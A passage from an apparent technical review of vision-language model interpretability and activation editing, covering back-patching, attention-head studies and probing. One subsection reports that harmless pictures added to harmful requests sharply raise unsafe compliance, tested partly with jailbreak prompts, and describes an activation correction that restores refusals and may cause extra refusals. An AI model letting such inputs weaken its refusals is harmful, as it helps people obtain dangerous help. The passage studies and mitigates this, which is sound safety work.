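| Recalling facts | 0.3 (5.4) | 2.4 (38.4) | 1.8 (14.2) |
| Judging the mood of a scene | 2.1 (4.8) | 17.8 (28.6) | 5.5 (6.1) |

The fifth task was arithmetic with numbers shown in a picture. If the overall average weights every model and task equally, arithmetic scores rose by about eight points on average. Pixtral's improvement at judging mood accounts for about a quarter of the total gain.

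Back-patching needs no training, but the model has to process the picture twice. Good layers also have to be found for each model and task, using questions with known answers. For a model with 28 layers, Nikankin and colleagues describe a search over up to 585 combinations of source, destination and number of layers. They report the best combination and don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing it, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. This matters most for small gains, such as Qwen2-VL-7B's 2.1 points at judging mood, which amounts to about five pictures out of 245.

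A larger test used 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral-12B and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers again searched for layers that worked well, but gains this large on so many questions are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Back-patching also gives the picture more processing, which might help whether or not the activations resemble text. As a control, the researchers also back-patched the text versions of the tasks. Text gained less than pictures in about 79% of cases, which they take as evidence that the resemblance to text matters. But text often had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B already answered 99% of the arithmetic questions correctly from text, and all three models got at least 97% on the mood questions. A fairer control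 would use text questions that are as hard for the model as the picture questions.

Repeating the procedure provides better evidence that extra processing alone does not improve accuracy. A second round lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, and further rounds lowered it more. The researchers think this happens because the activations become too different from what the earlier layers normally receive.

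### Why back-patching does little for facts

The late-alignment account most clearly predicts a benefit for factual recall, yet back-patching closed only 8% of the three models' combined gap on that task. For Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, the text control did better than back-patching in more than half of the settings. The best destination was layer 18 for Pixtral-12B and layer 20 for Gemma-3-12B, whereas copying into the first few layers should have worked best if the early layers were the bottleneck.

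Venhoff and colleagues also got poor results with back-patching on the three LLaVA models. It recovered 13% of the answers, slightly fewer than copying the text model's outputs to random positions did. They tested one pair of layer ranges per model, so a wider search might have found a better pair. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising an entity may also require better processing at the words of the question, which back-patching does not change.

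Some of the gap on facts may come from failure to recognise the person or landmark in the picture, rather than from timing. Gemma-3-12B lost 14.2 points with pictures in Nikankin and colleagues' test, but none in *Too Late to Recall*, where the researchers had removed the pictures it couldn't name. The questions also differed, but recognition failures are an obvious explanation for at least part of the difference. Copying activations back to earlier layers can't fix those failures.

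### A proposed reason for late use

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag and colleagues propose that visual tokens get little attention in early layers because the image encoder has already made them rich in meaning, while words arrive as embeddings that still need context. On this account, the model works on the text in its early layers and retrieves visual information in its late ones.

Most of their evidence comes from running PaliGemma-3B, whose language model has 18 layers, on 100 to 200 examples. Copying the visual tokens' activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 hardly changed the model's output, with an average divergence of 0.20. Doing the same for the text tokens gave an average divergence of 34.23. They conclude that visual tokens change little between the early and late layers.

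Another explanation is that the model had already extracted the relevant information from the picture by layer 15, so altering the visual tokens no longer mattered. This would contradict late retrieval. Inserting visual tokens from a different picture at layers 15–17 would help decide between the two explanations. The large effect for text is unsurprising, since the text positions include the last one, where the model computes its next word.

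The attention measurements are also hard to interpret because at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The average attention to a visual token reportedly peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16, well below the average for a text token. With 1,024 visual tokens per picture, that adds up to about 1.33, but all the attention from one position can add up to no more than 1.

To test the explanation more directly, the researchers chose eight words from each caption and found the visual token closest to each. They replaced each of these tokens with the matching word's embedding before the first layer, and attention to those positions rose. They argue that the token's form must have caused the rise because its meaning stayed the same. But the closest visual token may not mean the same as the word, especially if image and word embeddings are almost at right angles at this stage. The test also didn't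 include unrelated words, which might have attracted just as much attention. The researchers didn't show that the replacement made answers more accurate.

They also removed the attention heads that attended most to visual tokens and had another model, Gemma-3-12B, judge the results.

| Heads removed | Captions judged correct | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
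| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

The drop for captions suggests that these heads help the model describe pictures. Answer accuracy provides no such evidence, because it rose and then returned to its starting level. With 100 to 200 examples, a four-point change could be due to chance.

The larger PaliGemma2-10B didn't follow the same pattern either. Its attention and feed-forward networks changed the visual tokens strongly in the early layers, whereas those in the two smaller models changed them only slightly. Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation by retraining a model with earlier integration.

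### Visual tokens that are readable from the first layer

*LatentLens* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that visual tokens become meaningful only in later layers. The method describes a visual token by finding the text representations closest to it. For a patch showing part of a church tower, it found accurate descriptions such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer. The logit lens, an older method that converts an activation directly into likely next words, produced some sensible words for the same patch, but only at a late layer.

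Other researchers may have found late alignment because they made comparisons within a single layer. Venhoff and colleagues used autoencoders trained on text from the same layer, and Nikankin and colleagues compared tokens within a layer. According to Shanbhag and colleagues' summary of *LatentLens*, visual tokens entering the first layer are more similar to later-layer representations of words, which already reflect context, than to early-layer ones. A visual token can therefore have a clear meaning and still differ from early-layer text.

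This weakens the claim that the information arrives late, but the early layers might still be unable to use it. *LatentLens* also found that the similarity between visual tokens and their closest texts usually rises with depth. A patch whose closest text is "large tower with clocks" doesn't identify a particular church, and identifying one may require the model to combine many patches over several layers. Changing the early visual tokens into a form closer to early-layer text, without adding information, would test whether their form prevents the model from recalling facts.

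TokenSwap's results with pictures of written words suggest that the answer will differ between models. These pictures pass through the same encoder and adapter as photographs. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 70.7% on text, 69.0% with pictures of the words and 52.3% with pictures of the things, so most of its loss came from difficulty recognising what the pictures showed. LLaVA-OV-7B fell from 71.0% on text to 31.5% with pictures of the words and 30.1% with pictures of the things. Its trouble starts with getting even written words from a picture into the language model, although it may simply be bad at reading.

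## Editing activations in models that generate text, 2024 to 2026

Other edits add a vector to the activations or scale the outputs of attention heads, instead of reusing the model's own activations as back-patching does. Researchers have tried these edits on three problems: pictures that make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, mentions of objects that aren't in the picture, and wrong answers to simple questions about a picture. In October 2026, three papers tested ideas behind these edits, including whether an answer that can be decoded from the activations affects what the model writes, and whether editing carefully chosen attention heads works better than editing random ones.

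### Refusals that weaken when a picture is added

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using text. When a language model is built into a vision-language model, adding a picture to a harmful request can make the model comply more often. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need for its answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an unsafe answer to 61.5% of the requests with the picture and to 1.9% without it.

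The picture's content hardly affected the rate, which was 56.9% with a blank picture and 57.2% with a picture full of noise. The rate was only 5.5% when a caption replaced the picture.

The researchers compared the final layer's activations at the last position of each prompt and found that prompts with pictures formed one cluster and text-only prompts another. The researchers suggest that a picture pushes the activations away from the region where the model learned to refuse. The clusters alone can't establish this, since a picture could change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusing. A better test is to undo the shift and see whether the refusals return.

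Let $h(x,\text{image})$ be the activation for request $x$ with its picture, $h(x,\text{blank})$ the activation with a meaningless picture, and $h(x)$ the activation for the text alone. At full strength, the corrected activation is

$$h(x,\text{image})+\big[h(x)-h(x,\text{blank})\big].$$

The term in brackets removes the change that any picture causes. The difference between this picture and a meaningless one remains, so the model can still use what the picture shows. (The paper's formula for applying the edit subtracts the bracket, which would add the shift a second time. This is probably a misprint, because the derivation adds it.)

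One version computes the bracketed term separately for each request, which takes two extra runs of the model. The other uses a single direction for the whole dataset, the first principal component of all the bracketed terms, which may not point the same way as the average shift.

The table shows results for two of the three models. The second set contains 330 prompts that people had written to get around safety training, paired with photographs from COCO. LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA measure usefulness on ordinary questions.

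| Model and input | Unsafe, first set | Unsafe, second set | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 1.9% | 12.7% | – | – |
| With picture | 61.5% | 21.5% | 79.2 | 68.0% |
| With picture, single direction | 5.4% | 8.3% | 78.7 | 65.9% |
| With picture, per request | 3.2% | 4.6% | 77.3 | 66.1% |
| ShareGPT4V, text only | 4.1% | 10.2% | – | – |
| With picture | 57.1% | 19.3% | 92.3 | 66.7% |
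| With picture, single direction | 1.9% | 3.8% | 90.1 | 65.2% |
| With picture, per request | 1.5% | 1.1% | 91.4 | 66.1% |

The correction restored most refusals and lowered usefulness by at most about two points. LLaVA-1.5-13B's unsafe rate on the first set fell from 31.8% to 0.8% with almost no loss of usefulness. This is good evidence that the activations at the last position affect whether the model refuses.

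On the second set, both corrected models in the table refused more often with pictures than they had with text alone, so the edit may do more than return them to their text-only state. It may make them more inclined to refuse in general. Neither usefulness test would detect this, because both use ordinary questions rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding a random vector of the same length would help show how much the direction matters.

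The pictures in the first set were harmless and unnecessary. If a request is harmful only because of what the picture shows, the text-only activation contains nothing that would make the model refuse, so the correction might fail. Developers who can retrain a model can instead train it on safety examples. Doing this to LLaVA-1.5-7B with a method called VLGuard lowered the unsafe rates to 2.0% and 0.8% and raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 87.8.

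### Invented objects and the two sources of a head's output

A generative model may mention a fork beside a plate because the two often occur together in text, even if the picture shows no fork. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) weakens the influence of text inside selected attention heads to try to reduce such errors.

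A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to. It therefore splits exactly into a part from the picture and a part from the text:

$$O=\sum_{j\in\text{picture}}a_jv_j+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_jv_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention to position $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector that the head copies from there. The effect of each part is how much the log-probability of the next word would fall if that part were set to zero. Measuring this directly would take two extra runs for every head, so Cheng and colleagues estimate all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each head's output would change the log-probability.

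Suppose the model is about to write "fork". In one head, the text part raises the word's log-probability by 0.4 and the picture part lowers it by 0.1. The method cuts the text part to half its strength or less. If the picture part raises the log-probability and the text part lowers it, the method keeps at least half of the text part. It does not change heads where both parts have the same effect.

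For each kind of conflict, the method edits only the few heads where the picture accounts for the smallest share of the total effect. In the example, that share is $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=0.2$. Editing about 11 heads for each kind of conflict worked best in the captioning tests.

The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.2% to 32.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The captions became slightly longer and mentioned at least as many of the objects actually present, so the models didn't avoid mistakes by saying less. VTI, an earlier method that steers activations, had already reached 37.6% and 35.6%.

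The results on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", are harder to interpret. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.3% when the absent objects in the questions were random, and from 79.0% to 84.4% on the adversarial set, which uses absent objects that often occur with those in the picture. But *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) reports 86.7% and 83.5% for the same model without any edit. Compared with those figures, the gains would be only 3.6 and 0.9 points. A different prompt or way of choosing the output could explain the higher starting scores.

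Cheng and colleagues also used one set of POPE questions to search for the best range of layers. The best accuracies in that search, 88.40% for LLaVA and 87.63% for Qwen-VL-Chat, match the main results reported for that set. The researchers therefore seem to have chosen the layers using the test questions, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

Most of the POPE gain came from recognising objects that were present, rather than from inventing fewer absent ones. Half of the questions ask about objects that are present, so both error rates can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 score. When the absent objects were chosen at random, wrong "no" answers fell from 13.6% to 8.6% of all questions and wrong "yes" answers fell from 3.1% to 1.1%, so about 70% of the improvement came from fewer wrong "no" answers.

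Another result raises doubts about why the method works. An invented object appeared in 34.7% of LLaVA's captions with only the strong cuts, for words that the picture opposes, in 35.2% with only the mild cuts, for words that the picture supports, and in 34.2% with both. Either half achieves nearly the full effect, although the strong cuts make the current word less likely and the mild cuts make it more likely. Weakening the text in a few heads may therefore help regardless of which conflict it resolves. Applying the same cuts to random heads would test this.

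The method needs access to the model's activations and gradients, and each output token takes 2.27 times as long to generate. Cheng and colleagues don't expect it to help when the picture and the text lead the model to the same wrong answer, or when the model misperceives the picture.

Their explanation of why attention is a poor guide to influence applies more widely. A head's share of attention on the picture can rise just because its attention scores for the text fell. A head can also attend strongly to the picture but copy vectors that cancel out or make the right answer less likely.

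### Strengthening helpful heads and weakening harmful ones

V-SEAM is a method for finding attention heads that make answers better or worse. Wang and colleagues first traced how visual information moves through LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. They changed only one detail of a photograph, such as the colour of a shirt, then patched activations from the original into the run with the edited version to see which layers mattered. Both models connected objects in the picture with words in the question earlier than they connected attributes or relations.

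To find helpful and harmful attention heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. A head counts as helpful if the replacement lowers this probability on questions that the model normally answers correctly, and as harmful if it raises the probability on questions that the model gets wrong. The search doesn't use the edited photographs.

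The edit multiplies the output of each selected helpful head by $1+\lambda$ and that of each selected harmful head by $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 1 with the size of the head's effect. It therefore doubles the output of the most helpful head and sets the output of the most harmful head to zero. The table gives accuracy on 12,647 yes-or-no questions from GQA, averaged over attributes, objects and relations.

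| Edit | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Remove ten helpful heads | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Remove ten harmful heads | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Rescale both kinds | 89.5% | 91.7% |

Removing ten harmful attention heads gives about 80% of the full gain, so most of the benefit comes from weakening heads. The same was true when researchers protected CLIP from misleading text.

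The researchers chose the heads using the same questions they tested on, which could exaggerate the gain. To check how much data the method needs, they also chose LLaVA's heads using random subsets of the questions and tested on all of them. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points with 10% of the questions, 4.9 points with 20%, and 5.5 points with all of them. When they used 20%, the other 80% played no part in choosing the heads, so overfitting explains only a small part of the gain.

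One head in LLaVA's first layer appears among the helpful heads for objects and the harmful heads for relations. Editing that head to improve answers to one kind of question could make answers to the other kind worse.

Wang and colleagues tested the heads on two other benchmarks, which they describe as out of distribution. On POPE, LLaVA gained 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8 points on the three sets of questions. These questions aren't very far from the original data, because GQA's object questions have the same form ("Is there a dog in this picture?"). Heads chosen using POPE itself did slightly worse than those chosen using GQA.

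The edited model also invented slightly more objects on two of the three POPE sets. The share of present objects that it recognised rose by about three points on each set. Together with the reported accuracies, this implies that the model wrongly answered "yes" to 6.6% of questions about absent objects on the popular set, up from 5.1%, and to 10.9% on the adversarial set, up from 9.7%. On the third set, where the absent objects were chosen at random, the rate fell slightly, from 3.3% to 3.0%.

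One explanation is that some of the harmful heads favour "no" whatever the picture shows. LLaVA's errors on POPE are mostly "no" answers, so weakening such heads would raise its accuracy without improving its use of the picture. The effect would resemble the fixed bonus that shifting CLIP's embeddings gives to each class.

However, a shift towards "yes" can't explain all the results. Wang and colleagues report that both edited models also beat the originals on COCOQA, which asks open questions about colours, objects and locations.

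### Right answers in the middle layers

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined errors that LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B made on POPE's adversarial set. Using the logit lens, Zhang found that the right answer was the most likely next word in at least one middle layer for 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

These figures may be weak evidence of what the models detected in the pictures. Zhang checked 12 to 21 layers per model and counted the right answer, out of two options, as present if at least one layer showed it. When a model wrongly answered "no", the right answer appeared in 95 to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", the right answer appeared in less than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern.

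The pattern fits LLaVA well, because 74% of its errors were wrong "no" answers, close to the share of errors for which Zhang could decode the right answer. The other two models fit it less well. For Qwen, the paper's counts imply that "no" appeared in a middle layer for 18 of 42 wrong "yes" answers, far more than 5%. Checking how often "yes" appears in the middle layers when the model correctly answers "no" would help settle the question.

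Zhang then tested whether the decoded answer affects the output, by copying activations from questions the model had answered correctly into questions it had answered wrongly. This corrected none of 50 answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and, for any combination of layer and position, at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the right answer is present in the middle layers but has no causal effect there.

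The design of the test makes this conclusion doubtful. Zhang used only pairs of questions with different right answers, so that copying an activation couldn't simply copy the right answer. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", then the right answer to the other question must be "no", and the model must have said "no" to it. Copying activations from that other question can only supply another "no", but only a change to "yes" counts as a success, so even an activation that completely determined the output would fail the test.

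A more informative test would start with questions that the model answers correctly, copy in activations from a question with the opposite answer, and count how often the output changes to match. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran a test closer to this with their pictures of objects in unusual colours. Patching the visual tokens often changed the answer to match the other picture, which Zhang's result doesn't contradict.

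Zhang also patched single attention heads. The paper reports 12,600 tests for Qwen, but its numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800, so the coverage is unclear.

Copying activations into one head in InternVL3 did change answers, correcting 13 of 50 in the first sample and 16 of 50 in a second. A random vector of the same length corrected 7 of 50, and the difference from 16 could be due to chance. The copied activations came from questions with the opposite answer, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the head more than from any information it received. The head also put only 0.3% of its attention on the picture.

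For LLaVA, Zhang added the prediction from layer 12 to the final prediction, which corrected 128 of the 149 wrong "no" answers but none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. For the other two models, Zhang added an instruction to say "yes" when in doubt, which corrected about a fifth of the wrong "no" answers and almost no wrong "yes" answers.

Both interventions seem to push the model towards "yes" in general. If so, applying them to every question would also change correct "no" answers to "yes". The reported correction rates depend on using the true labels to identify wrong answers. Zhang reports no gain in overall accuracy from applying one intervention to the whole benchmark, and presents the results as evidence for different types of error rather than as a usable fix.

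The study weakens claims that rest on the logit lens alone, such as Wang and colleagues' argument that attention layers pick up cues while feed-forward networks determine the answer. Their results from removing and rescaling attention heads don't depend on the lens, and neither do the captioning results from Causal Route Gating.

### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

Researchers often look for "visual heads" by measuring how much each head attends to the part of the picture that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested whether this finds heads that matter. They used 12 versions of the measurement to choose 100 heads at a time from Qwen3-VL-8B. The versions differed in the pictures, the kind of question, and whether they measured attention at the last word of the prompt, the words of the question, or the words of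 the answer.

The choice of version considerably changed which heads were found. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their 100 heads. Versions with different pictures shared a median of 84, versions with different kinds of question shared 55, and versions that read the attention from different positions shared 49. Which heads are identified as a model's visual heads therefore depends heavily on how researchers look for them.

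Kadir and Sonntag tested each set of heads by steering and by masking. In the steering test, they gave the model a grid of four photographs and forced the heads to attend to one of them. They measured how much more probable the right answer was when the heads attended to the right photograph than to a wrong one. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the picture. They measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, minus any fall with a picture unrelated to the answers.

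None of the 12 sets of heads steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. One set scored 0.148, compared with an average of 0.147 for its random controls. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a chosen set with just one random set, as earlier studies did, gives very little evidence about whether the chosen heads steer better.

The steering added 10,000 to the attention scores for the chosen photograph and subtracted 10,000 from those for the others, so each steered head attended almost entirely to the chosen photograph. Doing this to any 100 heads could easily affect the answer. In a small test with weaker steering, however, several chosen sets of heads seemed to do better than random sets.

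Masking gave clearer results. The next table shows the loss in probability for four sets chosen with COCO photographs. "Specific" questions ask the model to find something, such as a truck, and "general" questions ask what is happening in one part of a strip of pictures.

| Question | Attention read from | Masked everywhere | Masked only at question and options | Masked only at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
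| Specific | Words of the question | 0.126 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| General | Words of the question | 0.036 | 0.049 | −0.001 |
| Specific | Last position | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.003 |
| General | Last position | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.001 |

The heads in the first row were clearly more important than all 250 random sets that Kadir and Sonntag compared them with. They appear to carry information from the picture to the words of the question and the answer options, since masking them at those words had the full effect and masking them at the last position had none. Similar sets also mattered more than random ones in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

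Masking the 100 heads that attended most to the picture made almost no difference (−0.002). This weakens the case for choosing heads by attention alone, as Shanbhag and colleagues did when they removed the heads that attended most to visual tokens. They used different models and tasks, so their drop in caption quality may still be real, but they would need to remove randomly chosen heads as a control to show that the drop depends on those specific heads.

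V-SEAM is less affected because it chooses heads by the effect of removing them. Masking random sets hardly changed the results in Kadir and Sonntag's test, and removing ten random heads hardly changed accuracy in V-SEAM, so Wang and colleagues' claim that the harmful heads are unusual stands. The evidence for strengthening heads is weaker because their main comparison doesn't include amplifying random heads. Causal Route Gating also measures effects instead of attention, but it would benefit from a comparison with many random sets.

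### Whether reinforcement learning improves attention or perception

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. The four tasks were crossing a grid with holes, solving sums with playing cards, pushing boxes and finding objects in simulated rooms. The success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% on the grid and from 1.6% to 81.3% on the card sums.

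The researchers then asked the model simple questions about still pictures from these tasks, such as how many holes a grid has. Accuracy rose by up to about 11 percentage points. Training on 2,400 expert examples per task, which contained similar pictures, didn't improve these answers.

To find out what had changed, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the image encoder and on two layers of the language model at 11 points during training. Probe accuracy for the number of holes stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% in the encoder but rose from 80.6% to 91.7% in the language model's middle layer. On the box-pushing task, it stayed between 20.7% and 23.6% in the encoder and rose from 47.9% to 63.6% in the middle layer. The researchers conclude that the language model learned to use visual information better, while the encoder's perception didn't improve.

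The flat encoder scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Even before the training, probes predicted the number of holes more accurately from the middle layer than from the encoder. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained information that its probe failed to detect. Such a probe could also fail to detect an improvement. Counting the holes in a picture is arguably also part of perception, even if it happens in the language model.

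Before the training, a probe could read the right number of holes from the model's middle layer for 80.6% of the pictures, but the model gave the right number for only 28.9%. The probe was trained on labeled examples of this exact task, so not all of the difference is information that the model could easily have used.

The average attention to a visual token, relative to the average over all tokens, also rose slightly during training, from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether more attention to the picture would improve the answers, the researchers added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of all visual tokens in the second half of the original model's layers. Like adding one vector to every visual token, this changes the total attention a head gives the picture, but not how the head divides that attention among the picture's parts.

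| Task | Original model | More attention to the picture | More attention to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting holes | 28.9% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Reading cards | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Counting boxes | 25.0% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
| Recognising objects | 78.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

The gains are small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 180, 180, 140 and 800 questions, which would mean 9, 2, 4 and 14 more correct answers. But all four results improved, and adding attention to the text never helped. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the edit raised accuracy at counting holes from 42.2% to 53.3%, slightly above the 51.9% from reinforcement learning.

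This supports the claim that too little attention to the picture causes some errors, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning works mainly by increasing attention. Training the constant on a small set of questions about the box-pushing task raised relative attention to visual tokens from 0.411 to 0.632, far more than reinforcement learning did. Yet the edits with a constant usually gave only part of the improvement, so reinforcement learning probably also changed how the language model processes the picture in other ways.

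The study doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that generative models often fail to use visual information they have received, or Hua and colleagues' finding that some models lose accuracy mainly because they can't recognise what a picture shows. Counting holes in a simple game is a narrow test of perception, and a model that has learned to use such pictures better may still fail to recognise an unfamiliar object in a photograph.
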